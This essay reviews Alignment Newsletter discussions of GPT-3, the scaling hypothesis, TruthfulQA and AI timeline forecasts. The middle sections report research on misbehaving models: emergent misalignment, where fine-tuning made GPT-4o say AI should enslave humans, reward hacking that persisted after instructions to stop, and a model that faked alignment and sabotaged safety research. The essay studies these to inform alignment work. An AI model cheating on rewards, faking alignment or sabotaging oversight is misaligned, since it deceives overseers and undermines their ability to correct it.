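Shah wrote that he had long heard people quietly suggest that ordinary training on varied enough tasks could produce general reasoning, and he called GPT-3 "a powerful demonstration" of this. His one criticism was that the model needed 50 examples to identify the task as addition, when one should be enough.

OpenAI's own results largely answer that question.

| Task | Accuracy with one example | Accuracy with many examples |
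|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 99.6% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 65.5% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 78.7% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 27.4% | 29.2% |

GPT-3 nearly always got two-digit addition right after one example, so it had little trouble identifying the task. The other 49 examples mattered on harder sums, where they seem to have helped it get the answer right. This is a different puzzle from Shah's, but it is still odd, because a person who knows how to add doesn't get better at it by reading 49 more sums.

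Shah gave a paragraph to misuse, which had been the main worry about GPT-2. OpenAI had monitored online forums and found plenty of talk about misusing language models but no successful deployments. Shah then connected GPT-3 to inner alignment, the problem of making the goals a model acquires match the goal it was trained on. For example, if an agent is rewarded for reaching an apple that always lies on grass during training, it may learn to head for grass. Its developers would see nothing wrong until someone put the apple on sand.

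The inner alignment worry, as Evan Hubinger and colleagues described it in 2019, concerns a more capable version of this agent. Training might produce a network that searches for ways to achieve some objective, and that objective might not be the one its developers intended. Shah thought GPT-3 supported the premise that ordinary training can produce a network capable of general reasoning. He added that it did not show a network searching for ways to achieve a goal of its own. He was right not to claim more, since a model can learn a task from its prompt without having such a goal.

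### Why researchers had overestimated few-shot learning

A year later, in June 2021, Shah reported in AN #152 that the few-shot results were somewhat inflated. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) pointed out that researchers usually try several prompts on a large set of labelled examples and report the score of the best one. That prompt may contain only five examples, but choosing it took many more, which someone with a new task and only five examples would not have.

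To measure the difference, Perez and his co-authors tested nine models, from 82 million parameters up to GPT-3, on facts such as where someone was born. They had about 12 prompts for each kind of fact and tried to choose the best one using only five examples. One method put four examples in the prompt and tested the model on the fifth, repeating this for each of the five. The other fed in the examples one at a time and scored each prediction. Either method gave only 20 to 40% of the improvement that the best prompt offered over an average one, and accuracy was 5 to 7 percentage points below the best prompt's. With the largest GPT-3, the first method found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

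In the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #152*, Shah estimated the inflation at 3 to 5 points, a little below the paper's figure. He added that researchers also use labelled examples to choose other settings, so the true inflation could be greater.

A correction of a few points doesn't change his main conclusion from AN #102, because it can't explain a jump from under 20% to 100% on two-digit addition. Perhaps the more important finding for alignment was that a smaller model with the best prompt often beat a larger model whose prompt the researchers had chosen using five examples. A poor score might therefore mean that a model lacked an ability, or just that nobody had found the right prompt.

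### The scaling hypothesis

Shah made his broadest claim about language models and alignment in AN #156, in July 2021. That issue of the Alignment Newsletter led with "The Scaling Hypothesis", an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Gwern argued that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger versions on varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data.

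Gwern's argument tracks how the loss falls as a model learns to predict text one character at a time. With 64 possible characters, random guessing gives a loss of 6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 64). Learning which letters are common reduces it to 4 or 5 bits, and learning words to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model has learned grammar and some meaning, but it may still describe a person as alive in one sentence and dead in the next. Learning to avoid such errors might reduce the loss by a ten-thousandth of a bit. The model also learns arithmetic late, because it helps predict so few sentences, such as one that gives the total after a man with six eggs finds fourteen more. Gwern thinks models learn most of what people call intelligence while the loss falls by the last few fractions of a bit.

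Gwern put the human-level loss at about 0.7 bits. One reader objected that published estimates ran from 0.6 to well above 1, so GPT-3 might already predict text better than people. Gwern replied that he had deliberately rounded down because the studies used formal writing and people with little practice at the task. The objection has some force, because if a model can predict text better than people and still reason much worse, the loss is a poor measure of how close it is to human intelligence.

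Shah broadly agreed with the essay and found it a bit shocking how few people, including AI safety researchers, took the hypothesis seriously. As far as he could tell, the main effect on those researchers had been to make it more fashionable to expect powerful AI soon. He knew of only three or four who had changed what they worked on.

### Does the data matter more than the objective?

Shah gave one example of what should change. If the scaling hypothesis is true, he wrote, the training objective ("predict the next word") matters relatively little to what a model is like, and the dataset matters much more. Arguments that start from the reward function used to train an AI system would then tell you little about the systems people actually build. He laid out his reasoning in the comments:

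1. Much of a model's ability comes from huge amounts of nearly free data, so an alignment method that can compete has to include training on such data.
2. For any reasonable objective, some dataset would produce an aligned model. Choosing an objective takes perhaps tens of bits of information, while a dataset contains millions. You could also have an aligned model write the text and train a new model to predict it.
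3. If you don't control the dataset, the choice among simple objectives therefore makes little difference.
4. So a future GPT need not be "trying" to predict the next word. Developers could have trained it to fill in missing words instead and got much the same model. It would be a mistake to expect it to manipulate people into becoming more predictable just because that would lower its loss.

Shah said the third step was probably the weakest. A reader pointed out that you can know a suitable dataset exists without knowing how easy it is to find, and that some objectives might make an aligned model far more likely. Shah conceded that he hadn't shown otherwise, but still believed his conclusion. Counting bits doesn't resolve the disagreement either, since a single bit can determine whether a system maximises or minimises a reward. Another reader worried that the fourth step was too reassuring.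 Shah replied that he wasn't predicting harmless behaviour, and agreed that a model with unknown goals might behave well until it saw a chance to turn on people.

Evidence from 2025 supports his point about the data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security holes the user had not asked for. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans when asked unrelated questions. It did not do this when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class. Both cases used the same objective and the same kind of code, so the difference came from the surrounding text.

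He was less right about reward functions. Developers now follow next-word training with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Because the reward determines which of its own attempts a model learns from, the objective shapes the data, and step three no longer applies. Anyone who had started from the reward function would have predicted that models trained this way would cheat to get their reward. According to the research roundup *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights May 25*, leading models did so 30% of the time on some tasks. They acknowledged that they were cheating and continued even when asked not to.

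In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also pretended to be aligned in other tests and tried to sabotage safety research. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it still cheated, but the other bad behaviour mostly disappeared. The reward explains why the model cheated, but the wording around the task largely determined whether it also misbehaved in other ways. Shah's claim holds up fairly well for next-word training, but he should not have extended it to reward functions in general.

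### Practising on models that know more than their users

In AN #141, in March 2021, Shah had reported a more practical response to GPT-3. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed that alignment researchers practise on existing models that are "narrowly superhuman", meaning that they know more about some subject than the people using or supervising them. For instance, GPT-3 had presumably absorbed a lot of medical knowledge, but it didn't reliably use it to give a worried patient the best answer. Getting it to do so would count as alignment in her sense, because the model already had the ability and the work was to direct it towards helping people.

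Cotra's criteria excluded some obvious ways to make a model more useful. Researchers could not just train a bigger one, since that adds ability without improving alignment. She wanted them to look for general techniques that would still work on stronger models, rather than build in expert knowledge of one field. She also wanted them to pick problems that were difficult in an interesting way, whereas a company would pick the easiest profitable ones. She held up OpenAI's work on summaries as an example to follow. OpenAI had used human feedback to train a language model to write better summaries than the human-written reference ones.

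She thought the main benefit would come later, because researchers who had already dealt with the ordinary problems would have time to think about new ones, such as a model that behaves well only until it can get away with behaving badly. The work would also build practical skills and tools, and might help researchers find or check a full solution.

Shah was "very sympathetic" to Cotra's kind of research and especially liked that many people could do it. He was building a benchmark partly to encourage it. He still thought his own conceptual work was more important, but said he wouldn't be surprised to take on such a project within two years. He didn't explain in the issue why he ranked his own work higher, which would have been useful to readers, since he was telling them that this research was a strong baseline for other research to beat.

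Later in 2021 the Alignment Newsletter covered Daniel Ziegler's more detailed requirements for such projects. In his example, people help train a model to answer questions about a paper when they can read only the abstract and the model can read all of it. The researchers can then check its answers against those of people who have read the whole paper. Simple methods should do badly enough to leave room for improvement, and Ziegler thought it would be especially good if making the model larger didn't help, because that would show that the problem was mainly one of alignment. Shah liked the criteria but noted that they emphasized "fuzzy" tasks, where success is hard to measure, less than Cotra had.

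### When larger models were less truthful

AN #165, in September 2021, covered *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans made up of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly. Larger models did worse on it. In Shah's example, GPT-3 was asked what rules all artificial intelligences follow, and it answered that they all follow the Three Laws of Robotics. No such rules exist, but text containing the question is likely to be about Isaac Asimov's novels. Lin and her co-authors called this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that training encourages because it is a likely continuation. A model that predicts text better should give more of these answers.

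Larger models did give more false answers, although they did better on ordinary trivia questions of a similar form. GPT-3 with a "helpful" prompt did best, answering 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, according to the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #165* (2021). Shah liked the test as an example of a failure that doesn't immediately go away as models become more capable, but he suspected that better prompts might easily fix it. A more capable model, told that the questions were about the real world, might work out that Asimov was irrelevant. He wanted to see how smaller models did with the helpful prompt.

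In 2022 Evans, Lin and Hilton reported that even with that prompt, larger versions of GPT-3 did not give more truthful and informative answers. So the prompt alone did not reverse the trend, at least up to GPT-3's size.

On the multiple-choice version of the test, however, DeepMind's larger Gopher models did better than the smaller ones, which Shah called surprising in AN #173. This may be partly because Lin and her co-authors had used GPT-3 to filter the questions, which lowered GPT-3's score. But that can't fully explain it, because *Scaling Language Models* (2021) notes that larger models also did worse in three other families, including GPT-2. Gopher's training text was also filtered more for quality and included more scientific papers. If that made the difference, it fits Shah's claim in AN #156 that the data matters most.

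The improvement with size was slow. Evans and his co-authors had data from only three model sizes per family. They 		extrapolated the trend for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned with human feedback. If that trend continued in a straight line, a model with a billion times GPT-3's parameters would still score only 48%. They expected actual progress to be faster, and fine-tuning for truthfulness had already helped much more than size had.

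Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) warned in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that a flaw in the format could inflate the multiple-choice scores, and released a corrected version. TruthfulQA also can't distinguish a model that is mistaken from one that says something it has reason to think is false, even though AN #165 was titled "When large models are more likely to lie". *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* introduced MASK, a test designed to separate the two, and found that larger models did not necessarily become more honest.

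## How did language-model scaling affect the newsletter's forecasts of powerful AI?

Shah wrote in AN #156 that the scaling hypothesis had mostly made it fashionable among safety researchers to expect powerful AI soon. He based his own, later forecast largely on a study of how much computation brains do. Ajeya Cotra, the Open Philanthropy researcher who later proposed practising alignment on models like GPT-3, wrote the study to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Shah devoted all of AN #121, in October 2020, to her draft.

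### Biological anchors

Cotra's starting assumption was that a neural network using about as much computation as a human brain would probably be transformative. She estimated the compute needed to train one with the algorithms of 2020, then worked out when somebody could afford it. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Her middle estimates run like this:

1. The human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second.
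2. An artificial network would need about ten times as much, a figure Cotra reached largely by intuition.
3. Such a network would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, some 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.
4. Scaling laws give the amount of training data. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that data should grow as the number of parameters to the power 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, while other work pointed to 1 or more. Cotra chose 0.8, which led to about 10^13 data points.
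5. Each data point has a horizon, the length of time the model must act before training can tell whether it did well. Predicting a word takes a second or less, but a research project might take years. Training costs roughly 10^30 FLOP for every second of horizon.

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two or three years. She thought the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double about every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

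For a rough calculation using these rates, suppose a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, about what DeepMind got when it trained AlphaStar, its system for playing the video game StarCraft, and that better algorithms halve the compute needed every three years. Training with a one-second horizon then becomes affordable around 2033. By 2050 the largest budget is about $500 billion, which buys the equivalent of 2 × 10^35 FLOP, enough for a horizon of about two days.

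The horizon therefore matters a great deal, and nobody knew what it should be. Cotra put 20% on horizons of up to 17 minutes, 30% on up to 12 days and 15% on up to 32 years. She put another 10% on a calculation based on the information in the human genome, and 10% on the computation of all animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. She put only 5% on the computation one brain does in 32 years, about 10^24 FLOP. AlphaStar had already used a tenth of that, so on that view transformative AI should have been very close. The last 10% covered the possibility that none of these was enough.

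The result was a median of 2052 for the year when someone would be able and willing to pay for the training. Cotra rounded this to 2050 for transformative AI itself. She guessed that possible delays, such as regulation or a shortage of data, roughly cancelled out the chance of finding a cheaper way to build it. The earliest median she found plausible was 2040 and the latest was 2080. When she posted the *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she warned that the numbers were still very much in flux.

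### Shah's version

Shah adopted Cotra's graph with a few edits and got a median of about 2055. He said he rarely found quantitative models compelling enough to adopt like this, and normally used them only to inform his intuitions.

He moved weight from long horizons to short and medium ones, which made his forecast earlier. He argued that even if a scientist needs a working year to produce one data point, that is only 2,000 hours, near the bottom of Cotra's long range. He also dropped the genome calculation because he doubted that the usual scaling laws would apply to such a compact network.

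His other edits made his median forecast later. A $1 billion training run by 2025 implied a project costing perhaps $10 billion, about 40% of Google's annual research budget, and he thought companies would spend less. He also expected developers to need time to make such a system aligned and reliable, and thought a public backlash might delay its use. These last two delays alone would have moved his median to 2055 or 2060.

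A reader objected that a model doesn't have to be aligned to make money. A trading firm, for example, can limit its losses by limiting how much of its fund the model controls. Shah replied that he couldn't see a trading system having an effect like the industrial revolution's, and that if one did, its risks would almost certainly not be limited. This is a reasonable answer about a system that powerful, but it doesn't show that alignment problems would slow the profitable steps toward building one.

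### What bees suggested

Step 2 of Cotra's method, the conversion from brains to artificial networks, was one of the least certain. In March 2021 Guilhermo Costa tried to reduce that uncertainty in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?*, which Shah summarised in AN #141. Bees and some neural networks can both learn to classify images from a few examples. After various approximations, Costa found that the networks matched the bees with a thousandth of the compute. Putting that ratio into Cotra's model moved the median from 2050 to 2035, but Costa advised readers to move only to about 2045 because the comparison was very uncertain.

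Shah liked the post but thought the comparison favoured the networks. It may have, since engineers build image classifiers to classify images, while evolution shaped the bee's brain for flying, navigating and finding food. The ratio could be quite different for a task that neither was specially built for. Even after discounting for this, Shah "wildly" guessed that a transformative model would need a twentieth of the brain's compute, 200 times less than Cotra's estimate of ten times the brain's. He thought this would bring the date forward to about 2045, before allowing for doubts about the report as a whole.

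### From loss to test scores

Cotra's model used language-model results only to estimate how much data a network needs. Lukas Finnveden used them more directly, in a post about how good a larger GPT would be. Asya had said in an earlier issue that she was uncertain how a lower loss would translate into progress that mattered. She welcomed Finnveden's post when she summarised it in AN #136, in February 2021.

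Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used the benchmark scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper. He plotted the scores against loss rather than size, because OpenAI had trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, far more than was efficient for the small models, which made them look too good compared with the largest. He scaled the scores so that random guessing was 0 and his estimate of the best possible score was 1, then used Kaplan and colleagues' equations to work out the cost of reaching each loss. He fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves, and preferred the S-curves because progress should slow near the maximum.

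Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least a thousand times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute would be enough. That would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, falling to perhaps $1–10 billion after five to ten years of improvements in hardware and software. He thought such a model could probably handle customer service, routine code and much of a personal assistant's work, but doubted it would transform society.

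It would also have about 10^15 parameters, close to Cotra's median. Asya found this "quite noteworthy" because one estimate came from test scores and the other from brains, and the agreement made her more confident that both were in the right range. That is some evidence for both, but Cotra's 80% range ran from 3 × 10^11 to 10^18, and Finnveden's figure depended on treating near-perfect benchmark scores as roughly human ability.

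One language researcher disputed that in the comments. On many benchmarks the human score is limited by disagreement among the people who labelled the answers, so a model can match it without being reliable. Fine-tuned models had already almost matched people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, and nothing transformative had followed. Finnveden agreed that GPT-3 scaled up a million times would not do the work of a journalist, manager or programmer as competently as a person. Models have since become much better at programming than that exchange would suggest, but they were trained in ways that GPT-3 was not.

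### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

Most of Finnveden's categories improved steadily as the loss fell. The exceptions were arithmetic and unscrambling words, where the smaller models made almost no progress before scores rose sharply. Finnveden thought this happened because the tasks were narrow and became easy once a model had learned the trick. He concluded that a modest increase in scale was unlikely to produce a sudden jump across a wide range of tasks.

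Matthew Barnett made a simpler forecast in October 2021. He collected the perplexity of the best language models over time. Perplexity is the loss converted into a number of equally likely choices, so a loss of 1.6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five words. Barnett extended the trend until it reached estimates of how unpredictable English itself is, and concluded that human-level language models would probably arrive within a decade or two unless the trend broke soon.

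Sudhanshu summarised the forecast in Alignment Newsletter #169 that November and found that it broadly matched his intuitions. He went further, predicting that in about ten years algorithms would produce virtually all the content people see, and that nobody would be able to tell it from professional work. Shah said he would generally adopt forecasts made this way, perhaps with slightly later dates because he expected growth in compute to slow. But he expected transformative AI to come "significantly later" than a human-level language model.

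He was right to separate the two. By some estimates GPT-3 already predicted text better than people, and it plainly hadn't transformed the economy.

Gwern Branwen attacked this kind of extrapolation in a forum debate the same month. He argued that the curve couldn't show at what loss a model would be able to learn new tasks from a prompt, or hack computers and escape onto the internet. GPT-3's loss had been roughly on trend, but few people had predicted what it could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Gwern. Barnett replied to Yudkowsky that researchers do study how loss relates to particular abilities, and that in Google's work on a chatbot, the relation between loss and human ratings had been almost a straight line. He said that if Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps, Yudkowsky should pick something measurable and predict one.

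Barnett's reply is a fair defence of forecasting average performance, but it doesn't help a safety team that needs to know which dangerous ability the next model will have, because the average can change smoothly while that ability goes from useless to reliable.

### Why Chinchilla pointed both ways

Chinchilla, the DeepMind model that beat one four times its size by training on more text, had no clear effect on these forecasts because its implications depended on the forecasting method, as Shah explained in AN #173 (2022). Forecasts that extend a trend in performance should move earlier, since the same compute now produces better performance. Cotra's method instead fixes the number of parameters by reference to the brain. A model of that size now needs much more data, so training it takes more compute and the forecast moves later. Shah thought the later date might be right, since it wasn't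 obvious that the result changed how large a model had to be.

Finnveden had already estimated the second effect in the comments to *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (Finnveden, 2022). He raised the exponent for data from 0.8 to 1 and increased the data for a trillion-parameter model from about 160 billion points to 21 trillion. These changes raised the median compute for Cotra's brain-sized networks about 300-fold. Most of the increase came from the new data figure for the trillion-parameter model, and the exponent contributed only a factor of about three. In another discussion of the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, a reader considered only the exponent and estimated a delay of a few years. Another replied that forecasts should still shorten overall, because any given level of performance now took less compute.

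Chinchilla outperformed a larger model, which is a reason to doubt any forecast that holds the parameter count fixed. One reader of AN #173 suggested that human brains might themselves be "undertrained", in which case a smaller network with more data could match them. Shah called this another reasonable way to update, but pointed out that brains might learn more from each experience than artificial networks do.

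### How the forecasts have done

In April 2022 Finnveden compared PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, with his curves without refitting them. Its average score was on trend, with some categories above and others below. PaLM-2's results in 2023 were similar. GPT-4's average was also on trend, but OpenAI had published scores for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. Finnveden noted that models should have beaten the trend a little, because algorithms had improved. He also thought newer, harder benchmarks would be more informative, since models had nearly solved some of the old ones.

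Cotra's date has held up less well. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that in 2020 she had put about 15% on transformative AI by 2036, and she moved her median from 2050 to 2040. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She had expected it to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but efficiency tripled each year. She also made some smaller errors in the same direction. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had forecast, a difference that compounds to more than 200-fold in five years.

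Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 16 months. She deliberately slowed that to two or three years. Even 16 months would have been too slow, since efficiency that triples every year halves the compute needed in under eight months. Shah described her adjustment in AN #121, but none of his four edits dealt with the rate of algorithmic progress, the number that mattered most, and his lower estimate of spending made the forecast worse.

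Shah's view of training horizons has held up better. The horizon in Cotra's model is how long training has to wait for feedback, and Shah suspected that training with short horizons could achieve more than Cotra assumed. If anything, recent progress suggests he was right, because models that learned mostly by predicting the next token now often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more. Alexander argues that AI has already passed the "seconds" horizon, because models can do tasks that take people hours, but the time a task takes a person is different from Cotra's horizon.

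Correcting the inputs changes the forecast a lot. Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023 to include AI speeding up AI research, which gave a median of 2043. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's version in 2025, the date became 2030. Forecasts made in 2026 still differ widely, partly because they are about different things.

| Forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
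| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 |
| Shah, 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2055 |
| Barnett, 2021 | Human-level language model | Within a decade or two |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| Davidson's model with Crox's inputs, 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2026 | An "Automated Coder" | Before late 2029 |
| Range of current forecasts according to Alexander, 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | Late 2020s to 2040s |

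Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures, had forecast his milestone for late 2029 and moved the date earlier within three months. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander attributes dates later than the 2040s to people who expect the current approach to AI to fail, whereas Cotra assumed the opposite.

Forecasters who agree about the technology can still give very different dates if they choose different milestones. If a milestone required AI to beat strong professionals in every occupation, a single especially difficult occupation could delay it for years. As AN #121 pointed out, a model that was superhuman in some fields and poor in others might be transformative long before then.
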